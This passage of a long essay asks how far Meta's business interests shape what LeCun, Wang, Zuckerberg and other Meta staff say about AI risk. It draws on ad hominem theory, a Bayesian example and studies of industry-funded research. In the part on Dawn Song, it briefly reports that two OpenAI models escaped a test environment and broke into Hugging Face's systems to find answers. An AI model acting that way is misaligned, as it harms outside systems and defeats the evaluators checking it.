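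Meta's commitments would be better evidence of sincerity if they were expensive. The $1 billion fund equals less than 1 percent of what Meta expected to invest in 2026. According to a New York Times report summarized by Platformer, one Meta project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, came with up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, and officials held no public meeting before announcing the deal. Zuckerberg's essay presents the same project as a model for other communities and mentions that local teachers received $50,000 bonuses.

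He also offers to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that its engineers can find security problems before release. That would expose some of Meta's most valuable work to outsiders, but he offers it as a substitute for reviews that might delay a release. Early access is probably less burdensome than such reviews for a company trying to catch up.

A promise of privacy may cost Meta more. Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a mode in which even Meta cannot see what people tell them. Since December 2025 Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements, which it could not do with conversations it cannot read. The loss would depend on how many people turned the mode on and how easy Meta made it to find. Meta might also gain customers who would not otherwise trust an agent with their private affairs.

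The plan for the board deals most directly with catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him to be the sole decision-maker. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria and review whether each model meets them. The directors depend on his votes, but they could still embarrass him by objecting in public, so the promise matters somewhat. It would matter much more if they ever stopped a release that Meta wanted. When Meta published Muse Spark Open two months later, it cited its own safety framework in the announcement and did not mention the board.

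## LeCun after Meta, and the risk warnings from inside the company

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, so his later statements help show whether his opinion of AI risk depended on his job. That year, Wang and a group of researchers hired at great expense took over the company's most important AI work. Their statements help show whether Meta makes its employees skeptical of AI risk or only hires people who already are.

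### What LeCun said as he left and afterwards

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that, by its account, AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear and get lawmakers to pass rules that shut out open models. The attack was a weak example for his charge, because the attackers had used Anthropic's own closed model, Claude. But he had already made the same charge against three laboratories in 2023. Meta still employed him when he repeated it, though he was reportedly preparing to leave and so had less reason than usual to please the company.

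By May 2026 LeCun had left Meta. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports that he told Axios, "Don't listen to CEOs." He said they had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", and that people should listen to economists instead. He was talking mainly about predictions of mass unemployment, but he also objected to talk of extinction, saying that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read such things and believed them. Taken literally, his advice also covers Zuckerberg, who promises everyone a superintelligent agent, although in 2023 LeCun had presented Meta as the honest exception.

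LeCun went further at the VivaTech conference in Paris that June, saying that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He compared them to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, which had resisted the printing press, and said that anyone who blocked language models as too dangerous was being "a medieval obscurantist". According to French Tech Journal, he dismissed doomsday security scenarios by saying that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those.

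| Subject | While he worked at Meta | After he left |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' motives | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were attempting regulatory capture (2023) | Companies like Anthropic are lobbying to make open source illegal (June 2026) |
| Who can be trusted with AI | Rival leaders have an "unwarranted superiority complex" (2023) | There is "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in thinking only a few can control AI (June 2026) |
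| Language models | They will not lead to truly intelligent machines (2023) | They are "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" (June 2026) |
| How society will cope | Engineers will make AI safe as they did airliners (2023) | People will deal with AI's dangers as they did with spam and scams (June 2026) |

LeCun's view did not soften after he left Meta, and on one point he used almost the same words as before. If he had been hiding a fear of AI to keep his job, he could have admitted it in 2026 or stopped talking about the subject. That makes it hard to believe he was insincere for Meta's sake. A commenter had raised a milder suspicion in 2023, that he avoided conceding points in arguments because he might have to explain himself at work. His conduct counts against that too, because he was no more conciliatory in June 2026, when he no longer answered to anyone at Meta.

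Loyalty to Meta does not explain this well either. His admission about Llama 4's fudged test results embarrassed the company. He said at VivaTech that he left because of disagreements about research. In 2025 Zuckerberg set up a group called TBD Lab to connect LeCun's old laboratory with the team that built Llama, and the laboratory was drawn into short-term work. There was also talk of restricting what its scientists could publish. LeCun had asked about publishing before he took the job in 2013, and the prospect of losing that freedom was one reason he left. He evidently did not adopt his belief in openness to please his employer.

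Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out, because LeCun still had a public reputation as a skeptic to protect, and twelve years at Meta could have left him with habits of thought that persisted after the company stopped paying him. He told the VivaTech audience that he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

### AMI Labs as a new interest

LeCun's new company makes the test much weaker. He founded AMI Labs to work on world models, AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave, rather than on language models like ChatGPT. At VivaTech he described its aim as "leapfrogging" the rest of the industry. He said the large labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying anything else. He called people who expect language models to become superintelligent "LLM-pilled".

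LeCun now has a direct financial interest in one of his main reasons for calm, the claim that language models will never be intelligent enough to be very dangerous. An investor who believed that these models were about to surpass people would have little reason to fund his company, which offers a slower alternative. By the standard he recommended in May, listeners should be wary of him as well as the chief executives he criticized, who gain by exaggerating their products.

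However, LeCun held this opinion before he had a commercial interest in it, when Meta was spending billions on language models and the opinion benefited neither him nor his employer. The work that became AMI Labs also began inside Meta, under the same name and with Zuckerberg's support. In this case, his belief seems to have led to his commercial interest, though AMI Labs may still make it harder for him to give up the belief if the evidence turns against it.

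AMI Labs does less to explain the rest of his view. If world models did lead to human-level intelligence, as he hopes, AMI Labs would be building the kind of machine that Russell and Bengio worry about. LeCun would then have the same reason as any other AI developer to want the public and lawmakers to stay calm. He had roughly the same incentive at Meta, so leaving the company did not remove his conflict of interest on the general question of whether powerful AI is dangerous.

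LeCun still has a stake in open models after leaving Meta. He is promoting Project Tapestry, a plan for organizations in different countries to train a shared open model without giving each other their data. He argues that AI assistants will soon control most of what people read and hear, and that democracy will be "in big trouble" without a wide choice of them. He may be right, and he could well hold this view even if he had no project of his own. But a ban on powerful open models would stop Tapestry, just as it would have stopped Llama.

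LeCun's departure from Meta would be a clean test of whether commercial interests explain his views only if he had retired from the industry or taken a job that did not depend on the future of AI. He has also been away for only about a year. In his VivaTech talk in June, he described language models as a means of spreading knowledge, not generating it. Five months later, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Whether he revises that description will be better evidence of how he handles unwelcome findings than his consistency up to June.

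### The July statement on pacing AI

The second test looks at different people with the same employer. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It says that the companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

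*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers. The specialist said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but not a pause itself.

The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), made on the first day, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Sixty-two worked at Meta, compared with 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Anthropic is far smaller than Meta, so the difference in willingness to sign must be even larger. Meta's staff may worry less, or may feel less free to voice their concerns. Many of them also work on social networks and have no particular reason to sign a statement about AI research.

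The seniority of Meta's signers matters more than their number. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, signed and wrote that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for" and would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". Zhao holds nearly the same title LeCun held at Meta, which still has the same advertising business and data centers, but has publicly expressed almost the opposite opinion. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, also signed, as did Ananya Kumar, a research lead in TBD, the group whose creation had helped drive LeCun away.

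Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, gave the most detailed reasons of any of the company's signers. She is also a Berkeley professor who has studied computer security for years, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Her comment cited two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, which show that AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, while taking ExploitGym, had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Song could therefore base her case on recent evidence from her own field rather than on speculation about superintelligence.

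Song called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that society might never need, and warned against arbitrary thresholds that would stifle innovation. LeCun had similarly complained of "arbitrary limits on computation levels" in 2023, and Meta could have endorsed much of what she wrote. But she also argued that nobody can safely invent the tools for a slowdown in the middle of a crisis, so governments should help to build them now. Someone could one day use those tools on Meta. By signing, she still spoke against her employer's interest, though less strongly than if she had called for an immediate slowdown.

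Other Meta employees wrote more bluntly. Michael Tontchev, who leads the platform for the company's safety tests, thought superhuman AI would probably arrive within three to ten years and that the means of controlling it were not on track to be ready. He compared resisting a superintelligence to playing chess against one: "You will just lose." Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer, wrote that the necessary guardrails could not be left to any single private company. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist, thought good outcomes were most likely but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Several of Meta's signers work on safety or security, fields that tend to attract people who worry about AI, so the signers are not a representative sample of its staff.

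These signatures count against the idea that Meta selects people for their skepticism. Song's opinion was public before Zhao and the others signed anything. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction, lists her as a Berkeley professor, with no role at Meta. Meta still gave her a senior position. It may not have been able to choose, because it was trying to catch up by recruiting from a small group of top researchers and would have had trouble finding enough of them if it had turned away everyone who took catastrophe seriously.

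Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reported the next day that Zuckerberg disagreed with the petition. He repeated his objection in September. His chief scientist's signature seems to have had no effect on the company's position.

### Wang's warning of November 2026

Wang has far more influence over Meta's AI than the others who have issued warnings. Witman traces Zuckerberg's trust in him to a 44-minute phone call and a memo, which led to the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang published a post called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November as head of that division.

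Wang wrote the post in response to the Riemann hypothesis proof that Anthropic's mathematician had announced. According to Lichtenberg, he wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison, and that AI models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He wrote that the remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without limit. Giella also quotes Wang's broader claim that it was "equally hard" to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter and more capable than they are in every field.

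He did not treat this outcome as settled. He criticized people in the industry who assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. He wanted companies to depart "meaningfully" from what he called the default path, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reports that he urged companies to give priority to safety, alignment and security alongside technical progress. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.)

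Wang was worried about AI risk before he worked for Meta. In March 2025, three months before he joined, he published the paper "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The three also summarized it for TIME, according to the blogger thezvi in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. "Superintelligence Strategy" treats superintelligence mainly as a national security problem. It predicts that rivals will sabotage any country's aggressive bid to dominate AI, and it calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and includes loss of control among the risks.

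In both the paper and the post, Wang raises concerns about AI systems that improve themselves. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors offered governments a strategy for living with the danger, based on what rival states would do to one another. In the 2026 post, he addressed the companies building such systems and wrote that he could hardly imagine people staying in control of them. Seventeen months at Meta evidently had not made him less worried. He and LeCun hold opposite opinions, but each kept the view he brought to Meta, so the timing test gives the same kind of result for both.

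### Whether the warning helped or hurt Meta

A suspicious reader can find several ways Wang's post served Meta. The company had raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October, and shareholders are more likely to accept such sums if superintelligence is arriving. LeCun's remark about chief executives who talk up the power of their products would apply almost unchanged to the post. Wang was also drawing attention to something a rival had done, since the proof came from Anthropic. His hope for a future in which people have "greater agency and empowerment" closely resembles the promise of personal empowerment in Meta's August essay.

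The danger he chose to emphasize was also convenient. Few people openly favor unconstrained AI self-improvement, so he risked little by opposing it. After the post drew angry reactions, Wang pointed out that Zuckerberg had called on all labs, including Meta's, to use most of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of automating AI research. A company with billions of users, whose models had mostly trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, would benefit from such a rule.

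But the broader claim is hard to explain as advertising. Zuckerberg's plan depends on many agents checking one another. If people can't control a machine a thousand times more capable than they are, it's not obvious that handing out many of them would help. Wang might answer that Meta's personal agents will be much less powerful than that, but his post gave critics of the plan a useful argument. The comparison with the atomic bomb was also awkward, because Meta had published the weights of its most powerful open model five weeks earlier.

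The reactions suggest that the post did not help Meta. It drew more than eight million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, formerly President Obama's chief speechwriter, called it "f—ing madness" and said elected officials should do everything possible to stop the labs from handing control of humanity to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly listed Wang with people at other AI companies who had given similar warnings, and asked how many more it would take. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, argued for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which Wang's division existed mainly to build.

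Nobody quoted in these reports treated the post as a reason to trust Meta more than its rivals. Wang seems to have noticed, because his later messages helped the company more than his first. He told Favreau that he was saying only that this path was not inevitable, that he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done, and that Meta was investing more in safety every day. He also cited the company's decision to delay its Muse model for months. If he had set out to help Meta, he would probably have made these points in the original post. The simplest reading is that he wrote what he believed, then defended his employer when the post caused trouble.

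Neither Giella nor Lichtenberg reports a reply from Zuckerberg. His earlier statements partly overlap with Wang's. According to Platformer, Zuckerberg's August essay proposed monitoring in case laboratories achieved self-improving AI and the risk of losing control grew. But he was much less worried than Wang about where the industry was heading. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) reported that in September he said competition and liability gave AI companies enough reason to act safely on their own. Two months later, Wang asked companies to leave the default path, which would be unnecessary if those incentives were enough.

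Zuckerberg's appeal to liability is also hard to reconcile with Meta's earlier opposition to California's SB 1047, which was partly over liability for other people's misuse of its models. One can believe that existing law already deters carelessness and still object to a badly drafted addition. But a company that relies on the threat of lawsuits to keep the industry safe is in a weak position to object when legislators try to strengthen that threat.

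### Who at Meta dismisses the risk

In 2023 it was roughly fair to say that Meta's leadership dismissed AI risk, when LeCun was the company's best-known scientist and Clegg was likening fear of AI to past moral panics. By the end of 2026 that description was wrong about the chief AI officer, the chief scientist and the vice president of AI research. Newton wrote in August that the case for caution makes more sense the further one is from the executive suite, but Wang's post and Amodei's July signature were exceptions.

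Meta's critics can answer that these people's views make little difference, because Zuckerberg controls the company and has not changed course. He opposed the July statement after his chief scientist had signed it. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which Wang's own division had built. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that the release ended any hope of pacing the technology, since a coordinated effort fails if one party refuses to take part. Wang and Zhao may think that Meta can do more good by staying at the front than by stopping alone, which is what Amodei says about Anthropic. From outside, though, Meta has behaved much as it would if its leading scientists did not fear a loss of control.

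Meta has employed both LeCun, who thought the danger preposterous, and Zhao and Wang, who do not, so the company's commercial interest does not dictate what its employees believe about AI risk. Meta's policy has been steadier than its scientists' opinions and has stayed close to that interest. The charge of a commercial motive is therefore more plausible against Zuckerberg and Meta's political positions than against any particular scientist's views.

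## How far a conflict of interest should lower trust in a speaker

If Zuckerberg's business influences what he says about AI risk, his listeners still have to decide how much less to believe him, and whether his interests are a reason to doubt his arguments as well as his unsupported claims.

### When it is fair to bring up a speaker's interests

According to Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, logic textbooks usually treat an attack on a speaker's interests, called a circumstantial ad hominem, as a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought such attacks were sometimes fair.

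Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, imagine a discussion about acid rain. Wilma argues that reports exaggerate the problem and that dealing with it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think this is a useful contribution, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about the job, because she now has to do more to convince people. But she must be allowed to try. She could admit that her opinion is what anyone would expect from a coal company director, then cite an independent agency that reached the same conclusion. Bob would be arguing badly if he claimed that her job settled the question, or that nobody from a coal company could judge it.

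Wilma would have been open to attack whatever she said. If she had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have asked why she worked for a company that was causing it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out. The heads of AI companies face the same dilemma. Critics can accuse Zuckerberg of bias when he plays down the danger, and Amodei of hypocrisy when he warns of it while building the technology.

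Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, suggests questions for judging ad hominem attacks. One is whether the speaker's argument depends on their credibility. Another is whether the critic concludes only that the speaker is less credible, or that what the speaker says is false. In his example, a parent who smokes tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies that the parent smokes too. The child may fairly doubt the parent's sincerity. But if the parent produces evidence of what smoking does to the lungs, that evidence is as good as it would be from a non-smoker.

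Walton's questions depend on the difference between testimony, which listeners have to take on trust, and argument, which they can check. Stuart Russell could answer LeCun's argument that a machine would have no reason to protect itself unless someone gave it one without considering LeCun's employer, but he had to take LeCun's word that Facebook had stopped using time spent as a criterion. Much of what people say about AI risk mixes testimony and argument. A forecast that dangerous machines are decades away may come with reasons, but it also rests on an expert's feel for the field, which outsiders can't inspect.

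A conflict of interest can also distort an argument, mainly through what the speaker leaves out. LeCun and Zador's list of AI's real risks did not include social media, which is worth noticing even if every premise in their article is true. But readers can correct for such an omission by listening to the other side, without trusting LeCun less.

In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis coined "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. A Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", in a line quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). Lewis named the habit after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father make a point about triangles and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Lewis also imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank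 balance. Studying the man's psychology cannot show whether this is wishful thinking. Somebody has to do the sum, and it is worth asking what led him astray only if the sum turns out wrong.

C. S. Lewis argued that you should show that someone is wrong before explaining why they hold the belief. LeCun partly failed to do this when he attributed his rivals' warnings to a superiority complex, and so did the critics who answered him with Upton Sinclair's remark about people whose pay depends on their failing to understand something. But Lewis's example was a claim about a bank balance, which is easy to check. Nobody can yet check claims about superintelligence that way, and most people can't follow the technical parts of the dispute. They have to rely partly on experts, so they have good reason to ask which experts have something to gain.

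### A worked example

Hahn, Harris and Corner favor a Bayesian approach in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, because it can treat a source's reliability as part of an argument's strength. In Bayesian reasoning, people assign a probability to a belief and revise it as evidence arrives. How much a statement changes that probability depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the speaker is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false.

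The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks AI risk is equally likely to be low or high. An expert with nothing to gain then says it is low. Such an expert would say this with probability 0.8 if the risk were low and 0.2 if it were high, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The listener's odds that the risk is low should therefore rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 percent confidence.

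Next, suppose the speaker is an executive whose company profits when people are calm about AI, and who would say "low risk" with probability 0.95 if the risk were low and 0.85 if it were high. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1, so the listener's confidence rises only from 50 to 53 percent. The executive may well be right, but would probably have said the same thing either way.

| Speaker and statement | Probability if risk is low | Probability if risk is high | Likelihood ratio | Belief after starting at 50 percent |
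|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert says "low risk" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 in favor of low | 80 percent low |
| Executive who profits from calm says "low risk" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 in favor of low | 53 percent low |
| Executive who profits from calm says "high risk" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 in favor of high | 75 percent high |
| Executive who profits from alarm says "high risk" | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.1 in favor of high | 53 percent high |
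| Executive who profits from alarm says "low risk" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 in favor of low | 75 percent low |

If interest alone decided what the executive said, both probabilities would be the same, the ratio would be 1, and the listener would stay at the initial 50 percent. The reassurance would be evidence of high risk only if it were more likely when the risk was high. That could happen if a company campaigned harder as its private evidence got worse, but a critic would have to show that it was happening. Someone who was already 90 percent sure, for other reasons, that the risk was low should stay at about 90 percent after deciding to ignore everything Zuckerberg says.

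People should also trust a warning less when the speaker profits from it. If LeCun is right that alarm about AI benefits the closed laboratories, their leaders' warnings should persuade people as little as Meta's reassurances do. But he would still be wrong to treat those warnings as a reason for calm.

A statement against the speaker's interest can be much more informative. When the executive who profits from calm says that the risk is high, the ratio is 3. If the probability of a false alarm when the risk is low were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the ratio would be 15 and the listener would become 94 percent confident that the risk was high. How much Wang's warning should count therefore depends partly on how far it went against Meta's interests.

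Several speakers with a conflict of interest can together provide useful evidence, but only if they reach their opinions separately. Ten executives with the same probabilities, each speaking independently, would raise the listener's confidence that the risk was low from 50 to 75 percent, but ten executives whom one company had picked for their views would not.

An executive who says AI risk is low might be insincere, might have reasoned their way to a convenient belief, or might have got the job because of that belief. In any of these cases, the executive would probably say the risk was low even if it were high, so listeners deciding what to believe about AI don't need to know which one applies. The distinction matters much more to anyone who wants to blame the executive.

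*The Bias-and-Expertise Model* develops this reasoning further by treating the direction of a source's bias, the strength of that bias, and the source's expertise separately. In the example above, expertise widens the gap between the two probabilities and bias narrows it. The distinction matters for AI because nobody has a track record of predicting the effects of superintelligence. If even a disinterested expert would say "low risk" with probability 0.6 when the risk was low and 0.4 when it was high, hearing it would leave the listener only 60 percent confident that the risk was low. A conflict of interest would then remove less information, because the expert's statement carried less to begin with.

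The numbers are hard to choose. Meta's employees don't all say "low risk" regardless of what they believe, since 62 of them signed the July statement on pacing AI. LeCun seems to have held his opinion before Meta hired him and kept it after he left, so 0.85 is probably too high for the chance that he would say "low risk" on Meta's behalf if he believed otherwise. But the calculation needs the probability that he would notice if the risk were high, and his honesty does not settle that. People also tend to choose numbers that suit them. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* suggests that people judge a message by its source and also judge the source partly by whether its message is what they expected, so someone who already thinks AI is safe will find LeCun more reliable for saying so.

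### Studies of who pays for research

In other fields, researchers have measured how closely authors' conclusions match their financial interests. The most dramatic result concerns tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles, published from 1980 to 1995, on whether passive smoking harms health. Two trained assessors graded the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing.

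Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of them. Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year, and peer-review status. Only the authors' ties predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. If, for example, one in ten independent reviewers found no harm, that ratio would mean about nine in ten reviewers with industry ties did. The sample was small, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 477, but even 16 is very large.

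Authors with no known industry ties wrote the other ten reassuring reviews, so people could reach the convenient conclusion without being paid. The study also cannot show whether tobacco companies changed some authors' minds or found and supported the few who already agreed.

The effect is much smaller in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favorable conclusion, about two thirds of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

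Lundh and colleagues found that the usual faults of method did not explain the bias. Sponsored studies were no worse on most measures of method and were better at blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). The bias must enter in other ways. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the review, lists several possibilities, including how a sponsor frames the question, which results it publishes, and how much spin it puts on them.

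Later work casts some doubt on whether money alone is the problem. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled data on 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant link overall between commercial funding and how well treatments appeared to work. But trials in which the funder could influence the work exaggerated the benefits by 12 percent on average. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible, though they want others to confirm it.

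If a company's control over what its speakers say matters more than the money it pays them, Meta's speakers deserve different amounts of trust. LeCun insisted on the freedom to publish before he took the job, and he kept a university post. He was in a better position to disagree with Meta than whoever writes the safety report for a model it wants to release, even though Meta paid them both.

### Industry ties in social-media and AI research

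Meta has also funded academic research on its own products. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money, or collaborated with their employees, recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. They found such ties in 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent of the papers revealed them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties. Ties to Meta were the most common, involving 14 percent of the 1,210 authors.

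These figures do not mean that half of the research is biased, because having written one paper with a Google employee a few years earlier was enough to count as a tie, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether the papers' findings favored the companies. They did find that authors with ties were especially common on papers about how people share misinformation, and scarce on papers about the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This would suit companies that would rather blame users' choices than the design of their products. As with the tobacco reviews, companies may have changed what scientists studied, or they may have supported scientists whose interests already suited them.

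The ties are hard for anyone in the field to avoid. West and Carl Bergstrom, a co-author of the paper, disclose that Google paid for their accommodation at a conference in 2021. West also discloses that Meta paid for conference accommodation in 2023.

Ties to industry are also common in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Almost 28 percent had at least one author affiliated with a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. Bosten and Kleinberg count any such affiliation as a conflict of interest and do not claim that it has distorted the results. They point out that the field's main association, unlike most scientific journals, did not require authors to disclose conflicts, and that a checkbox on the submission form would largely fix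 this. Company funding may also affect which work gets noticed, since *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that other researchers cite papers funded by Big Tech more often.

Undisclosed interests also appear in the debate about regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence. Five of the article's 17 authors had links to companies that it did not disclose, and one of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research at the time. The call for evidence may be sensible, but waiting for more evidence would also delay rules that Meta might dislike. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also cites the paper behind Tegmark's tobacco comparison. That paper found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had worked for big technology companies or taken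 their money, so a disinterested expert like the one in the worked example may be hard to find.

### From drug trials to opinions about AI

A company that sponsors a drug trial can choose the dose, the comparison and the patients, and may be able to withhold a bad result. LeCun had no such control over the evidence about superintelligence, so the effect sizes from medicine, 1.27 and 1.34, can't be used to estimate how far to trust his public statements about it.

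Some of the ways sponsors influence research also apply to speakers, because they don't require data. A speaker can frame the question, as LeCun did when he said that people worry about AI only because they believe in a sudden take-off. A speaker can also report selectively or put a favorable spin on uncertain evidence. The passive-smoking reviews are a closer match than the trials, because the reviewers were interpreting evidence that anyone could read, and their conclusions still differed according to who paid them.

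The lack of data could make the bias stronger or weaker. Trial results limit how far a scientist can slant a conclusion, while a forecast about machines that don't exist yet leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking. But forecasts also depend on temperament, professional pride and politics, so commercial interest may have less influence on them. Studies of drug trials can't show which effect is larger.

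The medical evidence is also weakest on harms, where it would be most useful, because Meta's critics accuse it of playing down harm, not of exaggerating how well its models work. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers on whether sponsored studies reported harms more favorably, and the results were too uncertain to show a difference either way.

The weakness of Tegmark's tobacco comparison matters here too, because there is no established answer about catastrophic AI risk to check opinions against. Counting opinions might show that people at Meta are less worried about it than people at universities, but not which group is biased.

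These studies justify some suspicion of anyone, even an honest person, whose employer benefits from their conclusion. They apply most directly to what Meta says about its own tests, where it controls the design and decides what to publish.

### How people react to the charge

People seem to take accusations of bias very seriously. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students unfamiliar or invented scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. One was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, while others came with a sentence criticizing the study or the researcher. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale and were told to judge whether it was true, not whether they liked the researcher. The experimenters then repeated the test with 199 American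 adults.

| What participants learned | Average fall in support, students | Average fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher had made up data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher had made up data for an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
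| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers considered the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Criticism of the evidence did no more damage than a conflict of interest in either group, though Barnes and colleagues had expected it to do more. The differences among the first four rows and the falls in the last two were small enough to be due to chance.

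The participants had good reason to discount a claim when they learned that the researcher was a paid consultant, because they couldn't examine the research and had little more than the researcher's word for it. The experiment compared their opinions with those of people who had heard the claim without any criticism, not with what they had thought before hearing it. It therefore can't show whether they only returned to their original opinions, as they should, or began to believe the opposite of the claim.

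The weak effect of criticizing a researcher's competence is more worrying. LeCun's mistaken forecast about AlphaGo is evidence about how well he predicts progress in AI, and arguably more useful than knowing who employs him. But if the public reacts as these participants did, critics will discredit him more effectively by mentioning Meta.

Professional scientists may react differently. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scientists judging a researcher's credibility cared much more about the quality of the methods than about the source of the funding. They also note that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites accuse medical researchers of conflicts of interest, so the accusation can be useful to people whose case is otherwise very weak.

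A critic can raise a conflict of interest and still address the evidence. When P. N. Lee published a book arguing that passive smoking was not a hazard, Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, noted that the book did not mention Lee's work as a consultant to the tobacco industry. Law also acknowledged that the absolute risk was small, but pointed out that the harm was well established in two areas, lung cancer in adults and respiratory disease in children, and that Lee had not examined the second.

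## Testing the skeptical arguments apart from who makes them

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote on X that AI companies had enough reason to act safely without a coordinated slowdown. The next day Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, described the post as part of Zuckerberg's effort to keep Meta from "being stymied in catching up to competitors". Bernoff, in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, had made a similar point about the August essay, remarking that its case for spreading superintelligence widely is exactly what a third-tier AI company would say. Both writers may be right about Zuckerberg's motive, but the reasons he gave need an answer regardless of who gave them.

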